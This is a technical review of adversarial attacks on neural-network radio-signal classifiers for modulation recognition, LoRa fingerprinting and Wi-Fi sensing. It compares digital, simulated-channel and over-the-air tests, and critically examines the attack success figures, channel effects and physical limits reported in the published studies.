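# Robustness of radio-signal classifiers when the attacker acts through the physical channel

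## How a radio signal reaches a classifier, and what an attacker can change

A radio-signal classifier is a program that assigns a short recording of a radio signal to one of a fixed set of categories. The categories may describe how the signal carries its data, which device sent it, or how a person in its path was moving. Engineers long used hand-built statistics for this, but since about 2016 they have increasingly trained neural networks. A small, deliberately chosen change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a neural network give a wrong answer. Researchers first studied these perturbations in image classifiers, where experiments usually let the attacker edit the pixels directly. A radio attacker can rarely edit the classifier's input directly, because it is produced inside someone else's receiver. The attacker has to transmit a signal to that receiver, and experiments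 differ greatly in how much of the signal's path they include.

### From the antenna to the network

A transmitter sends data by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier wave. The receiver's antenna picks up that wave together with everything else on the same frequency. The electronics behind the antenna amplify the mixture, shift it down from the carrier frequency and measure it at regular intervals. Each measurement is an I/Q sample, a pair of numbers called the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components. On a plot with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis, the sample's distance from the origin is the wave's amplitude and its angle from the horizontal axis is the phase. A sample with I = 3 and Q = 4 has amplitude 5.

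The physical channel is everything that changes the signal between transmitter and receiver. Distance weakens the signal, and walls and vehicles reflect it, so that several delayed copies overlap at the antenna. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, also list drifting clocks, moving objects, interference from other transmitters and noise from the receiver's own circuits among the effects present in nearly every real system. In the simplest case, the channel shrinks and rotates each I/Q sample. If it halves the amplitude and shifts the phase by a quarter turn, a sample sent at (1, 0) arrives at (0, 0.5).

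Networks seldom get the raw stream. For modulation classification, O'Shea and West cut it into windows of 128 samples, scaled each window to the same total energy, and stored I and Q as two rows of numbers. Identifying devices takes more preparation. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain that finds the start of the packet, normalises it, corrects the frequency error between the two radios, cuts out the preamble (the fixed opening that every packet shares) and converts the result into a form meant to be independent of the channel. The network then scores each category and outputs the one with the highest score. All of this processing also acts on the attacker's perturbation. Scaling to a fixed energy, for example, removes absolute loudness, so an attacker's signal counts only in proportion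 to the rest of the window.

### Three things to classify

Modulation classification identifies the scheme a signal uses to carry its data, such as QPSK, which uses four phases, or QAM16, which uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase. O'Shea and West give spectrum enforcement as one use. A regulator monitoring a band wants to know which kinds of transmitter occupy it, without needing their cooperation.

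RF fingerprinting identifies individual transmitters by small distortions in their signals. Mixers, oscillators and amplifiers deviate slightly from their specifications, which causes distortions that differ from one device to the next but do not disturb communication. Ma and colleagues present the technique as lightweight authentication for the Internet of Things, where a receiver could verify a cheap sensor's identity from its waveform. Their test system distinguished ten off-the-shelf transmitters that use LoRa, a radio protocol for small devices.

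In Wi-Fi sensing, the transmitted signal is known in advance, and the information of interest is how the room has altered it. Many systems work from channel state information (CSI), the receiver's estimate of how the channel changes each frequency, because a person walking through the room changes those estimates. *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the American internet provider Comcast has added motion detection to its home routers, which notify the customer when something moves near a connected device such as a television or printer. Comcast acknowledges that home size, building materials and router placement affect detection, and it does not guarantee performance. On September 26, 2025, the engineering association IEEE published 802.11bf, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard that lets devices request transmissions from one another for sensing.

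### The received signal

Most of the literature starts from one equation. In the form that Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, give it, with the symbols slightly simplified, it reads:

*r* = *H*ₜ*x* + *H*ₐ*δ* + *n*

In words, the received signal is the channel times the transmitted signal, plus the attacker's channel times the perturbation, plus noise.

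| Term | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | the legitimate signal | the transmitter |
| *H*ₜ | the channel from transmitter to receiver | nobody directly; it follows from positions and surroundings |
| *δ* | the perturbation as the attacker sends it | the attacker, within a power budget |
| *H*ₐ | the channel from attacker to receiver | nobody directly; the attacker can estimate it and can move |
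| *n* | noise | nobody |
| *r* | what the receiver records | the sum of the above; the defender decides how to process it |

An attacker can add signals to the physical channel but cannot set it at will, although papers sometimes describe such an attacker as "controlling" it. Moving closer to the receiver or using a better antenna changes *H*ₐ in the attacker's favour, and an attacker with a good estimate of *H*ₐ can allow for it when choosing *δ* (Kim and colleagues call such perturbations channel-aware). But if a door opens after the attacker makes the estimate, *H*ₐ changes again. As the earlier rotation example shows, a perturbation meant to push the sample toward a wrong answer may then push it in a harmless direction.

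The equation also simplifies the physical channel. Kim and colleagues multiply each sample by its own channel value, which leaves out echoes that spill from one sample into the next, and they assume that the perturbation arrives exactly in sync with the legitimate signal. They also mention work in which the transmitter itself, rather than a hostile third party, adds *δ* so that an eavesdropper's classifier fails while the intended receiver still decodes the data. In that case, *δ* travels through *H*ₜ along with *x*, and the eavesdropper is arguably the attacker.

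The equation separates perturbation from two other problems. In a perturbation attack, the attacker adds to a legitimate signal, for example so that the receiver's classifier labels a QPSK signal as QAM16. In spoofing, the attacker transmits a signal to be accepted as another device or event, and the legitimate term *H*ₜ*x* is usually absent. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes an example in which an adversary trained one network to generate imitation signals, to be sent over the air, while the defender trained another to detect them. A fingerprinting system faces the same problem whenever one device tries to pass for another.

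Distribution shift involves no attacker, so the perturbation is zero. Errors arise because *H*ₜ, the hardware or the noise differs from what the training data contained, as when engineers train a classifier on indoor recordings and then use it outdoors. These errors can look much like those caused by an attack, but the remedy may well be different because nobody is choosing the changes to exploit the classifier's weak points.

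Attackers can also tamper with the training data, as Salmi and Bogucka showed in simulation in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (March 2026). The attacks discussed from here on target models that are already trained.

### What the attacker knows

Ma and colleagues use the common scheme of classifying attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model and its training data. A black-box attacker knows neither and must use a substitute model trained on signals from other devices of the same kind. A grey-box attacker knows some of this, such as the network's design but not the training recordings, or the reverse.

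This scheme comes from image classification, and radio adds two things an attacker may or may not know, *H*ₐ and the signal arriving at the receiver. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) point out in their review, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, that an over-the-air attacker with full knowledge must also know *H*ₐ. They class an attacker who has only an estimate of *H*ₐ, or its statistical distribution, as grey-box. The white-box attacker in Kim and colleagues' first experiments knows the exact signal arriving at the receiver, which in practice would mean knowing what the transmitter is about to send and when. A universal perturbation, one signal used for all inputs, removes that requirement.

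Black-box attacks are in one respect harder to mount in radio than elsewhere. A radio attacker, as Adesina and colleagues note, normally cannot query the victim's classifier and has to infer its behaviour from what the receiving system does next. Someone attacking an online image classifier, by contrast, can often submit trial pictures and see the results. The meaning of "black-box" also varies from paper to paper. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018), an early study of the subject, uses the term for both "no knowledge" and "limited knowledge", so two attacks with that label may rest on quite different assumptions. It is safer to compare papers by what the attacker knew and had access to in each.

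### How strong is a perturbation?

Papers give the strength of a perturbation as a power ratio in decibels, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. PSR is the ratio of perturbation power to signal power, PNR is perturbation power to noise power, and SNR is signal power to noise power. At a PSR of −30 dB, the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, its amplitude is about 3.2% of the signal's. The amplitude is 10% of the signal's at −20 dB and about 32% at −10 dB.

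Sadeghi and Larsson, who proposed PSR and PNR as measures for this field, also give the relation between them:

PNR [dB] = PSR [dB] + SNR [dB]

With an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, the PSR is therefore −10 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation nearly imperceptible when its PNR is at most 0 dB, meaning it is no stronger than the noise. The analogy with a change to a photograph that no human viewer would notice is imperfect, because a perturbation within this limit can still be large relative to the signal. At an SNR of 10 dB, the limit allows a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power, but at an SNR of 0 dB it allows one as powerful as the signal itself. PNR indicates how well the noise hides the perturbation, PSR measures the perturbation's power relative to the signal, and a reader needs the SNR to convert one to the other.

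The power budget in Kim and colleagues' equation limits what the attacker transmits, but the classifier responds to the signal that arrives, after the channel *H*ₐ has weakened it. An attacker whose signal loses 20 dB more on the way has to transmit a hundred times as much power for the same effect.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. Ma and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the classifier's answer differs from the true label, so the classifier's own mistakes count as successes. They criticise an earlier simulated study because its victim classifier was right only 61% of the time before any attack. By their formula, an attacker who did nothing would have had a success rate of 39%.

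### Three ways to run the test

In a digital test, the experimenter adds the perturbation to the classifier's input inside the computer. This amounts to setting *H*ₐ to one, because the perturbation arrives exactly as the attacker designed it. Ma and colleagues chose this test deliberately as the worst case for the defender. Kim and colleagues describe the same setting as the best case for the adversary and impractical for realistic channels. Both descriptions are correct, and they suggest that the results are close to an upper limit on what a given perturbation could do over the air. A test that uses real recordings can still be digital. Ma and colleagues used signals from physical devices but added the perturbation only after preprocessing, so their study does not show whether it would have come through synchronisation and frequency correction unchanged.

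A simulated-channel test passes the perturbation through a mathematical model of the channel before it reaches the classifier. Kim and colleagues' model includes loss with distance, random fading and obstacles that block part of the signal. The test therefore includes the shrinking and rotation that a digital test omits, and the experimenter can repeat it thousands of times under controlled conditions. No radio transmits anything, so the test cannot reveal effects that the model leaves out.

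In an over-the-air test, one radio transmits the perturbation and another receives it, so clock drift, amplifier distortion and imperfect timing affect the result even if nobody modeled them. Sagduyu and colleagues observe that over-the-air testbeds typically have fixed settings, so a good result in one laboratory may reveal little about performance elsewhere. They also describe emulation, an intermediate method in which real radios exchange real transmissions over an artificial channel that the experimenter can replay.

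### The benchmark behind many of the numbers

Much of the work on modulation classifiers, both digital and simulated, uses one dataset, RML2016.10a, which O'Shea and West released in 2016. It covers 11 modulations, eight digital and three analogue, at 20 signal-to-noise ratios labelled from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. Each combination has 1,000 windows of 128 I/Q samples, for a total of 220,000 windows. The digital signals carry the works of Shakespeare and the analogue ones a podcast episode. All the signals are synthetic, with fading, clock drift and noise applied in software. Sadeghi and Larsson chose the dataset because both the data and the code for a matching classifier, VT-CNN2, were public. Kim and colleagues used the same dataset and classifier.

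The dataset is still in use, although most of the networks first trained on it are not. *HFEMCNet* (September 2026) proposes a compact modulation classifier and evaluates it on this dataset and on the larger RML2018.01a, which has 24 modulations and includes over-the-air recordings. Salmi and Bogucka's 2026 backdoor study still targets VT-CNN2.

O'Shea and West published the generating code so that others could check it, and it contains errors that affect robustness research. It restarts the random fading from the same point for every stretch of signal, so the channel hardly varies across the dataset, and a classifier trained on it sees very little of the variation possible in *H*ₜ. The code also draws its analogue signals from the first moments of the podcast, which are nearly silent. Finally, it computes the strength of the noise with a wrong exponent, which doubles every SNR in decibels.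 For a signal of unit power, a label of 10 dB means a true ratio of 20 dB. A perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB would be level with the noise according to that label, but actually about 10 dB above it. Accuracy figures at a stated PSR remain valid despite this error, but claims that a perturbation was below the noise need rechecking if they rely on the labels for the noise level.

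## Experiments that add the perturbation directly to the classifier's input

Sadeghi and Larsson published the first result of this kind for modulation classifiers in 2018. Their target, VT-CNN2, is a small network from 2016 and is now dated, but many later experiments have kept their digital design, in which the perturbation reaches the classifier unchanged. When the attacker knew both the network and the input, the most favourable case for an attack, a perturbation about as strong as the noise made the classifier wrong on every signal. The dataset's doubled SNR labels probably affect that comparison with noise, but they don't affect results at a stated PSR. At a PSR of −10 dB, a universal perturbation cut the classifier's accuracy by half.

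Sadeghi and Larsson also computed a universal perturbation on a substitute network of a different design and shifted it by random amounts, out of alignment with the signal. The shifted perturbation did nearly as much damage. They called this a black-box attack, but Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, note that the attacker still had the whole training dataset. This report therefore classes it as a grey-box attack.

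Flowers and colleagues call these "direct access" attacks and note that the attacker would have to control the receiver's processing chain. Such an attacker could presumably skip the perturbation and change the classifier's output directly, so the results make more sense as measurements of the network. They don't show how much of the effect would remain after transmission to a real receiver. Kim and colleagues found that Sadeghi and Larsson's perturbation had almost no effect at low power once it passed through a simulated channel.

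### Random noise as a control

Any signal will make a classifier fail if it is strong enough, so an experiment has to separate the effect of the perturbation's design from the effect of its power. The usual control is Gaussian noise, a random signal, at the same power. On the 2016 dataset, Flowers and colleagues found that a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's energy pushed accuracy below 9%, the rate for random guessing among eleven modulations. Gaussian noise needed about 8 dB more power, roughly six times as much, to lower accuracy by the same amount.

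Such an advantage would arise even in a network that only multiplied each of its 256 input numbers by a weight and added up the products. If a perturbation matches the weights, all 256 small changes add up, whereas with random noise most of them cancel. The typical net change from noise is therefore smaller by a factor of 16, the square root of 256, which is a difference of 24 dB in power. Real networks are far from linear and the measured advantage is only 8 dB, but it arises for the same reason.

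The length of the input window also affects robustness. Flowers and colleagues trained three copies of one network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. The longest window gave the best accuracy on clean signals. Under strong perturbations the order reversed and the shortest window did best, which fits their expectation that a longer window lets in more of the attacker's energy.

### Ten LoRa transmitters and one receiver

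Ma and colleagues applied the same kind of test to RF fingerprinting in December 2025. A single receiver recorded their ten LoRa transmitters from two metres away, in an office with a clear line of sight. They trained three networks on 36,000 packets from each device, collected over four days. One was a convolutional network (CNN), which scans its input for local patterns. The other two, an LSTM and a GRU, are recurrent networks, which read the input as a sequence and carry information from one step to the next. All three identified the right transmitter for more than 92% of packets on every test day.

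Ma and colleagues first tested these networks against a white-box attacker who computes a new perturbation for each packet. At a PSR of −30 dB, the attack cut the CNN's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, which is worse than guessing. Gaussian noise of the same power had hardly any effect on any of the networks. Ma and colleagues also report a 96.2% success rate for the same method at −54 dB, which is higher than the 94.8% implied by the CNN's accuracy at −30 dB, where the perturbation has about 250 times the power. Since they also found that success rises with power, one of these figures is probably wrong, but the difference between the attack and noise is far too large for the discrepancy to affect the comparison.

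Making the classifier choose one particular wrong label took more power. Ma and colleagues picked one device as the target, and the CNN assigned 21.3% of packets to it at −30 dB, 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB. Their formula counts every packet that receives the target's label. If that includes the target's own packets, about 10% would count as successes without an attack, so the result at −30 dB would be modest.

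### One perturbation for every packet

Ma and colleagues used universal perturbations for their more practical tests. At −30 dB, one such perturbation made the LSTM misidentify 88.2% of packets, although the attacker knew neither the network nor its training recordings. However, the attacker's substitutes for both were fairly similar to the originals. The recordings came from the same ten devices, and the network was also an LSTM, with one layer half as wide.

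The success rate of universal perturbations rises to about 90% and stays there, however much power the attacker adds. A strong universal perturbation pushes every packet towards the same answer, say device 4, so the classifier is wrong about the nine other devices and right about device 4. With equal numbers of packets from *K* devices, the ceiling is 1 − 1/*K*, which is 90% for ten devices and 50% for two. The remaining 10% is therefore not evidence that the classifier resists the attack. Perturbations computed separately for each packet have no such ceiling, which is how they could bring accuracy down to 5.2%.

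The same thing happens with image classifiers. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found that a single perturbation made classifiers assign most photographs to a few "dominant labels". It suggested that these labels take up large regions of the space of possible images, so a perturbation in almost any direction tends to move an image into one of them.

The ceiling also affects how to interpret Ma and colleagues' results on transfer, which means using a perturbation against a network other than the one it came from. They made smaller versions of all three networks and tried every combination. The table lists the success rates against the three full-size networks.

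| Attacker computed the perturbation on | Against the CNN | Against the LSTM | Against the GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same CNN | 90% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| a smaller CNN | 52.3% | 86.1% | 74.5% |
| the full-size LSTM | 68.4% | 90% | 90% |
| a smaller LSTM | 78.5% | 90% | 90% |
| the full-size GRU | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| a smaller GRU | 86.8% | 90.1% | 90% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity of design. LSTMs and GRUs are similar, and perturbations transfer between them with almost no loss. But those results are all at the ceiling, so they cannot be used to compare substitutes. The CNN results can, and they do not fit this explanation well. The best substitute for the CNN was a small GRU, at 86.8%, and the worst was a smaller CNN, at 52.3%, which an attacker who knew only that the victim was a CNN could reasonably have chosen.

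Transfer can also fail when two networks perform different tasks. Sagduyu and Erpek (2024), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication*, ran a digital test on raw I/Q samples from two LoRa devices. One network identified the device and another distinguished genuine signals from imitations. At a PSR of −3 dB, where the perturbation has half the signal's power, a perturbation made for the device-identification CNN fooled it 98.7% of the time. A perturbation made for the other network fooled the device-identification CNN 56% of the time, compared with the 50% error rate expected from random guessing. Gaussian noise had little effect here either.

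### Adding practical obstacles

In one of several harder tests for the attacker, Ma and colleagues added universal perturbations from late August 2022 to recordings from late December and early January. The success rate against the CNN stayed close to its original 83.8%, so an attacker would not have to keep recomputing the perturbation, at least while the equipment stays where it is. The radios kept their two-metre arrangement, so the experiment did not test a change of location.

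Timing was a bigger problem. An attacker has to detect the start of a packet before adding anything to it, so the perturbation misses the opening. Ma and colleagues simulated this in software, adding a short delay for processing and travel. The attack succeeded less often, but extra power brought it close to the ideal case. A continuous, unaligned perturbation did worse. Sadeghi and Larsson, however, had found that alignment hardly mattered. The difference may be because modulation classifiers receive windows cut from anywhere in a signal, whereas the fingerprinting system always uses the same part of the packet.

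The hardest test combined these obstacles. The victim system now identified a new set of ten LoRa devices, while the attacker could learn only from the first ten, used a different type of network and still had the late start. At −18 dB, a perturbation computed on a GRU made the CNN misidentify 81.7% of packets, compared with about 0.4% for Gaussian noise. (The study's conclusion gives 80.5% for what appears to be the same experiment.) Results were stable over three days of recordings.

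Ma and colleagues describe this attacker as having almost no prior knowledge of the victim, which understates the attacker's advantages. Half of the attacker's devices were the same model of board as the victim's. More importantly, the same receiver made all the recordings, including the attacker's. *Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) treats access to the victim's receiver as a separate advantage. A different receiver adds its own distortions and sits in a different place, which makes it much harder to train a faithful substitute. Under that paper's scheme, the attacker in the combined test has limited access, one level above no access.

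### Power measured on a spectrogram

The PSR figures in Ma and colleagues' study refer to the classifier's input, which is a processed spectrogram. *Towards Scalable and Channel-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the receiver makes it. The receiver cuts the normalised preamble into short overlapping segments, calculates the strength of each frequency in each segment, and divides each segment's values by those of its neighbour. Because the channel barely changes from one segment to the next, the division cancels most of the channel's effect and leaves the device's distortions. The receiver then converts the result to decibels.

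Each entry is therefore a ratio on a logarithmic scale. At a PSR of −30 dB, the perturbation changes entries by about 3% of their typical size. For an entry of 10, that is about 0.3 dB, or a 7% change in the power ratio between two segments. No simple rule converts such a change into transmitter power, because a transmitted perturbation would also go through the normalisation, the division and the logarithm. Because the segments overlap, there may be no real waveform that would produce exactly the change the computer added.

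The noise in the comparison also went into the spectrogram, so the networks' tolerance of it is a poor guide to how they would handle ordinary noise at the antenna. But the comparison itself does not depend on the units, because the noise and the perturbation entered at the same point with the same power. It is good evidence that the networks are sensitive to particular directions of change, and that one such direction works on most packets, for months, and often on another network. Whether an attacker could produce that change by radio remains open, since the study did not transmit any perturbations.

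Ma and colleagues also did not check whether a receiver could still decode the perturbed packets. Albousayri and Hamdaoui criticise them and others for this, and their own digital test suggests that the check matters. They used a standard method to perturb raw I/Q samples from 12 Bluetooth devices, to try to make the classifier accept a signal as coming from a chosen device. A small perturbation did only a few percentage points better than random guessing, even with full access to the victim's receiver and classifier. A perturbation five times larger succeeded about 63% of the time, but only with full access, and it corrupted 14.6% of the bits.

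These results are much weaker than Ma and colleagues' 71.6% at −25 dB. The two studies used different devices, networks and input formats, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the gap. The bit errors matter most to an attacker who wants a forged message accepted. An attacker who only wants to disrupt identification can tolerate more of them, but leaving packets unreadable achieves little that ordinary jamming could not.

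## Simulated channels and physical limits on perturbations

Digital tests leave out the attacker's channel, but Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) included it in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*. Later that year, Kim and colleagues extended the work in the longer paper that gives the equation for the received signal, and added a defense based on randomized smoothing. Despite the first paper's title, both papers simulate the channel, and both again target the dated VT-CNN2. How much a perturbation weakens on its way to the receiver is still an open question, and studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined it for other targets.

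### What fading does to a perturbation

Kim and colleagues compared attackers with the same power budget. All of them knew the network and the exact signal arriving at the receiver, and their perturbations were perfectly synchronized with that signal. One attacker computed the perturbation as Sadeghi and Larsson had, as though it would reach the classifier unchanged. The others knew *H*ₐ and accounted for it. At low power, the first attacker barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, while the best of the others reduced it considerably.

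The first attacker failed because a perturbation works only if its many small pushes on the network's scores add up, and the channel rotates the samples that produce them. A rotation of 60 degrees halves a sample's push, a rotation of 90 degrees removes it, and a larger one turns it against the attacker. Kim and colleagues' model gives every sample its own random channel value. If the rotations are completely random, most of the pushes cancel each other out, and the perturbation does about as badly as random noise.

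Real channels usually disrupt the attack less than that. Over only 128 samples, *H*ₐ normally stays almost constant unless something is moving fast, so it rotates the whole perturbation by a single angle. A third of possible angles lie within 60 degrees of zero, where the perturbation would keep at least half its effect. An attacker who ignored the channel would therefore sometimes succeed by luck, which the simulation largely rules out. The result is good evidence that a channel can ruin a perturbation, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

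The attacks' success depended on the perturbation's power at the receiver as well as its direction. One channel-aware attack cancelled the channel exactly, so the perturbation arrived in the intended shape, but it did worse than an attack that delivered more power in a less exact shape. Cancelling a channel uses the most power where the channel is weakest, which leaves little of the budget for the other samples.

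Adding transmitters did not by itself strengthen the attack. In *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) divided one attacker's power equally among several independent attackers at different positions, and the classifier's accuracy fell no further than it had with one. Gaussian noise sent from two antennas also had little effect. A single attacker with several antennas, who knew the channel from each of them, reduced accuracy much more than an attacker with one antenna, but only when the attack exploited the differences between those channels from sample to sample. This advantage would probably shrink in a real room because it depends on channels that change from one sample to the next.

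### Knowing the channel and knowing the signal

The attackers in these first experiments knew far more than a real one would. Kim and colleagues then took some of that knowledge away, which lets us compare how much each piece helped. In the most informative comparison, one attacker knew *H*ₐ exactly but had only 40 previously collected signals to work from. Another knew the exact signal arriving at the receiver but only the statistical distribution of *H*ₐ. The first attacker did better, and at high power even beat the one who knew both the channel and the signal but used the power budget to cancel the channel.

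Ma and colleagues' universal perturbations suggest a reason. One perturbation worked on most of their packets, so the network is evidently sensitive in some of the same directions for different signals. A perturbation computed from old signals can therefore be a fairly good substitute for one fitted to the current signal. Randomly fading channels have no such common element, because a perturbation that suits one rotation works against the attacker at the opposite rotation. If all rotations are equally likely, no single perturbation suits most of them.

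The channel may also be the harder of the two to learn in practice. If the receiver also transmits on the same frequency, as a Wi-Fi router does, an attacker can estimate the channel by measuring those transmissions, because a channel has much the same effect in both directions. A monitoring receiver that only listens sends no signal for the attacker to measure.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the attacker's copy of the victim network with a substitute. When the substitute had the same design but different training data, the attack did about as well as one with limited channel knowledge. They tested only this substitute in the conference paper and took the result as a sign that such attacks transfer between networks. In the longer paper, they also tried a substitute with one more hidden layer than the victim. At high power, the attack using it did no better than the one that ignored the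 channel. They call the attacks with both substitutes black-box, although the first is grey-box.

How much an attacker gains from knowing the current channel depends on how predictable the channel is. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated an attack on a cellular system instead of a classifier. A phone in this system measures its channel from known reference signals called pilots, one neural network compresses the measurement, and a second network at the base station reconstructs it. The attacker interfered with the pilots, using about 40% of the pilots' transmitted energy, and knew only the statistics of *H*ₐ. When most of the attacker's signal travelled along a direct path, the reconstruction error was 0.84 dB, or about 1.2 times the energy of the channel. Gaussian interference produced an error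 of −10.31 dB, about 9% of that energy. Knowing the current channel helped the attacker much more when there was no direct path.

The channel statistics given to the attacker in this simulation included the direction and phase of the direct path, which carried ten elevenths of the average power, so the attacker already knew most of the channel. A real attacker would struggle to keep the phase up to date, because it shifts by half a turn whenever the path length changes by half a wavelength, or about six centimetres at 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency.

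Other recent simulations suggest that a strong perturbation can survive considerable disturbance. The target in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) is a radio link that uses neural networks to encode and decode messages. Fading, poor timing, frequency offsets and extra loss could weaken a perturbation transmitted with a quarter of the signal's power, but it still caused more errors than the same link had under the same conditions without an attack. This baseline is appropriate because fading causes errors of its own. The result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that channel-unaware attacks failed at low power.

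### Two receivers

If a perturbation must match the channel to work, it should fail at a receiver with a different channel. Kim and colleagues tested this with two receivers, each with its own simulated channel from the attacker. A perturbation designed for the first receiver's channel had no effect on the second receiver. They concluded that a channel-aware attack is inherently selective.

The two receivers' networks also had different training data, though they shared the same design, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the channel. In Kim and colleagues' own test, a perturbation computed on a substitute network with the same design but different training data kept part of its effect. The difference in training alone therefore probably does not explain a complete failure. The channel is the likelier cause, but a test with identical networks at both receivers would have settled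 the question.

An attacker who knew both channels could still fool both receivers with one transmission. Kim and colleagues counted this attack as successful only when both classifiers were wrong at once. They mention user authentication with sensors at several locations as a practical case. Each additional receiver in such a system gives the attacker another channel to learn, and one perturbation has to work on all of them. This provides some protection, but the simulation covers only two receivers and does not show how quickly the protection grows as receivers are added.

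Different channels also make it harder to train a substitute. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated a transmitter that uses a small network to check whether a band is free before sending. The attacker tried to make it mistake an occupied band for a free one, and had to train a substitute on signals received at a different position. Training the substitute on a different distribution of signals severely limited the attack, even though the attacker knew *H*ₐ, had no mislabelled training data and, in some of the tests, also knew the exact signal at the victim. Ma and colleagues' attacker did not have this problem because it had recordings from the victim's own receiver.

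Spoofing seems to depend on the channel in a similar way. In the simulations reported in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025), a second device at another position helped the attacker. The impersonation succeeded less often the more that device's channel differed from the receiver's.

### Limits on how a perturbation may vary

Researchers can also make a computer test more realistic without simulating a channel, by adding perturbations directly to the classifier's input but allowing only those that resemble something a radio channel could produce. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025, revised 2026) applied such limits to Wi-Fi sensing. They tested five network designs on four public CSI datasets, for tasks that included recognising a person's activity and identifying the person. They ran white-box attacks, universal perturbations and attacks through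 substitute networks, each with and without the limits, and tested defenses such as adversarial training.

The limits are based on how natural channels behave. Signals at neighbouring frequencies follow nearly the same paths, so their CSI values tend to change together. People move slowly relative to the Wi-Fi packet rate, so the values change gradually over time. Nearby antennas receive overlapping reflections, so their values change in related ways. The limits smooth out perturbations that would violate these patterns by jumping from one frequency, moment or antenna to the next.

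The limits greatly reduced the attack success rate on both activity datasets.

| Attack | Activity dataset | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | first | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| White-box | second | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Universal | first | 59.1% | 30.3% |
| Universal | second | 72.3% | 20.5% |

Success fell by about half on the first dataset and by almost three quarters on the second. In three of the four comparisons, the universal perturbation did slightly better than the white-box attack, which looks odd because a white-box attacker could always use the universal perturbation. In the study's first version, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested universal perturbations only at the highest power but averaged the white-box results over lower powers as well. If the revision did the same, the two attacks' figures are not directly comparable.

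The results behind these averages also vary widely. In the first version, the standard white-box attack without limits succeeded 57.4% of the time on one activity dataset and 47.6% on the other, with standard deviations of 41.7 and 41.1 percentage points. With a mean of 57.4%, the standard deviation can be at most about 49 points, which would require the attack to always work in some set-ups and never work in the rest. Most of the results must therefore have been close to one extreme or the other, so the mean does not describe a typical attack. Power explains part of the spread. Across all white-box attacks on the first dataset, success averaged 62.3% when the perturbation had a tenth of the input's power and 5.7% when it had a ten-thousandth. Testing a different mix of power levels would therefore change the average even if the networks stayed the same.

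Person identification was much harder to attack than activity recognition. The gap was narrower in the first version, where the same white-box attack succeeded 33.8% of the time on the identification dataset. That dataset and one of the activity datasets came from the same type of Wi-Fi hardware and had the same input format, so the difference probably comes from the task or the training data. An attack's success rate on one sensing task is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another, even on the same equipment.

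### Do tests without limits overstate the danger?

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that attacks without physical limits substantially overestimate how vulnerable these systems are over the air. At a given power, the best attack without limits must be at least as successful as the best attack within them, because an attacker who ignores the limits can also use every perturbation that obeys them. But the size of the overestimate depends on whether the limits describe what a radio attacker can actually do and on how close each search came to the best attack available to it.

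Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use the limits to approximate physical constraints, but they transmitted no attacks to check them. In the first version, the attacker has compromised the device that runs the classifier and alters the CSI just before the network receives it. The limits matter only for an attacker who transmits, so the results without limits are the relevant ones for this threat.

For that attacker, the limits may be too strict. They describe how natural channels vary, but a transmitter can put a strong signal on one frequency and nothing on the next. In Zhai and colleagues' model, the attacker chooses the signal on each frequency separately, subject only to a limit on total energy. The receiver's measurement at each frequency includes whatever arrived there, so a jagged change in the CSI is physically possible, although it might look suspicious and some receivers would remove part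 of it. For instance, the estimator in Zhai and colleagues' simulation assumes that echoes arrive within a short time, which in effect smooths its estimate across frequencies.

The limits may also be too loose, because they do not include *H*ₐ or the timing of the attack. A perturbation can vary smoothly over frequency, time and antennas and still arrive rotated, weakened or late. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this alone can make an attack fail if the attacker ignores the channel. Errors in the two directions could partly cancel, but nothing in the study indicates which is larger.

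It is also unclear how well the searches worked, and the results differ widely between the study's two versions. In the first, the limits reduced the average success of the white-box attack to 0.2% on both activity datasets and 1.0% on person identification. In the revision, the figures for activity recognition are 27.1% and 19.3%, roughly a hundred times higher. The networks and datasets also changed between versions, so the comparison is not exact, but a difference this large suggests that the result depends heavily on how the experimenters implement the limits.

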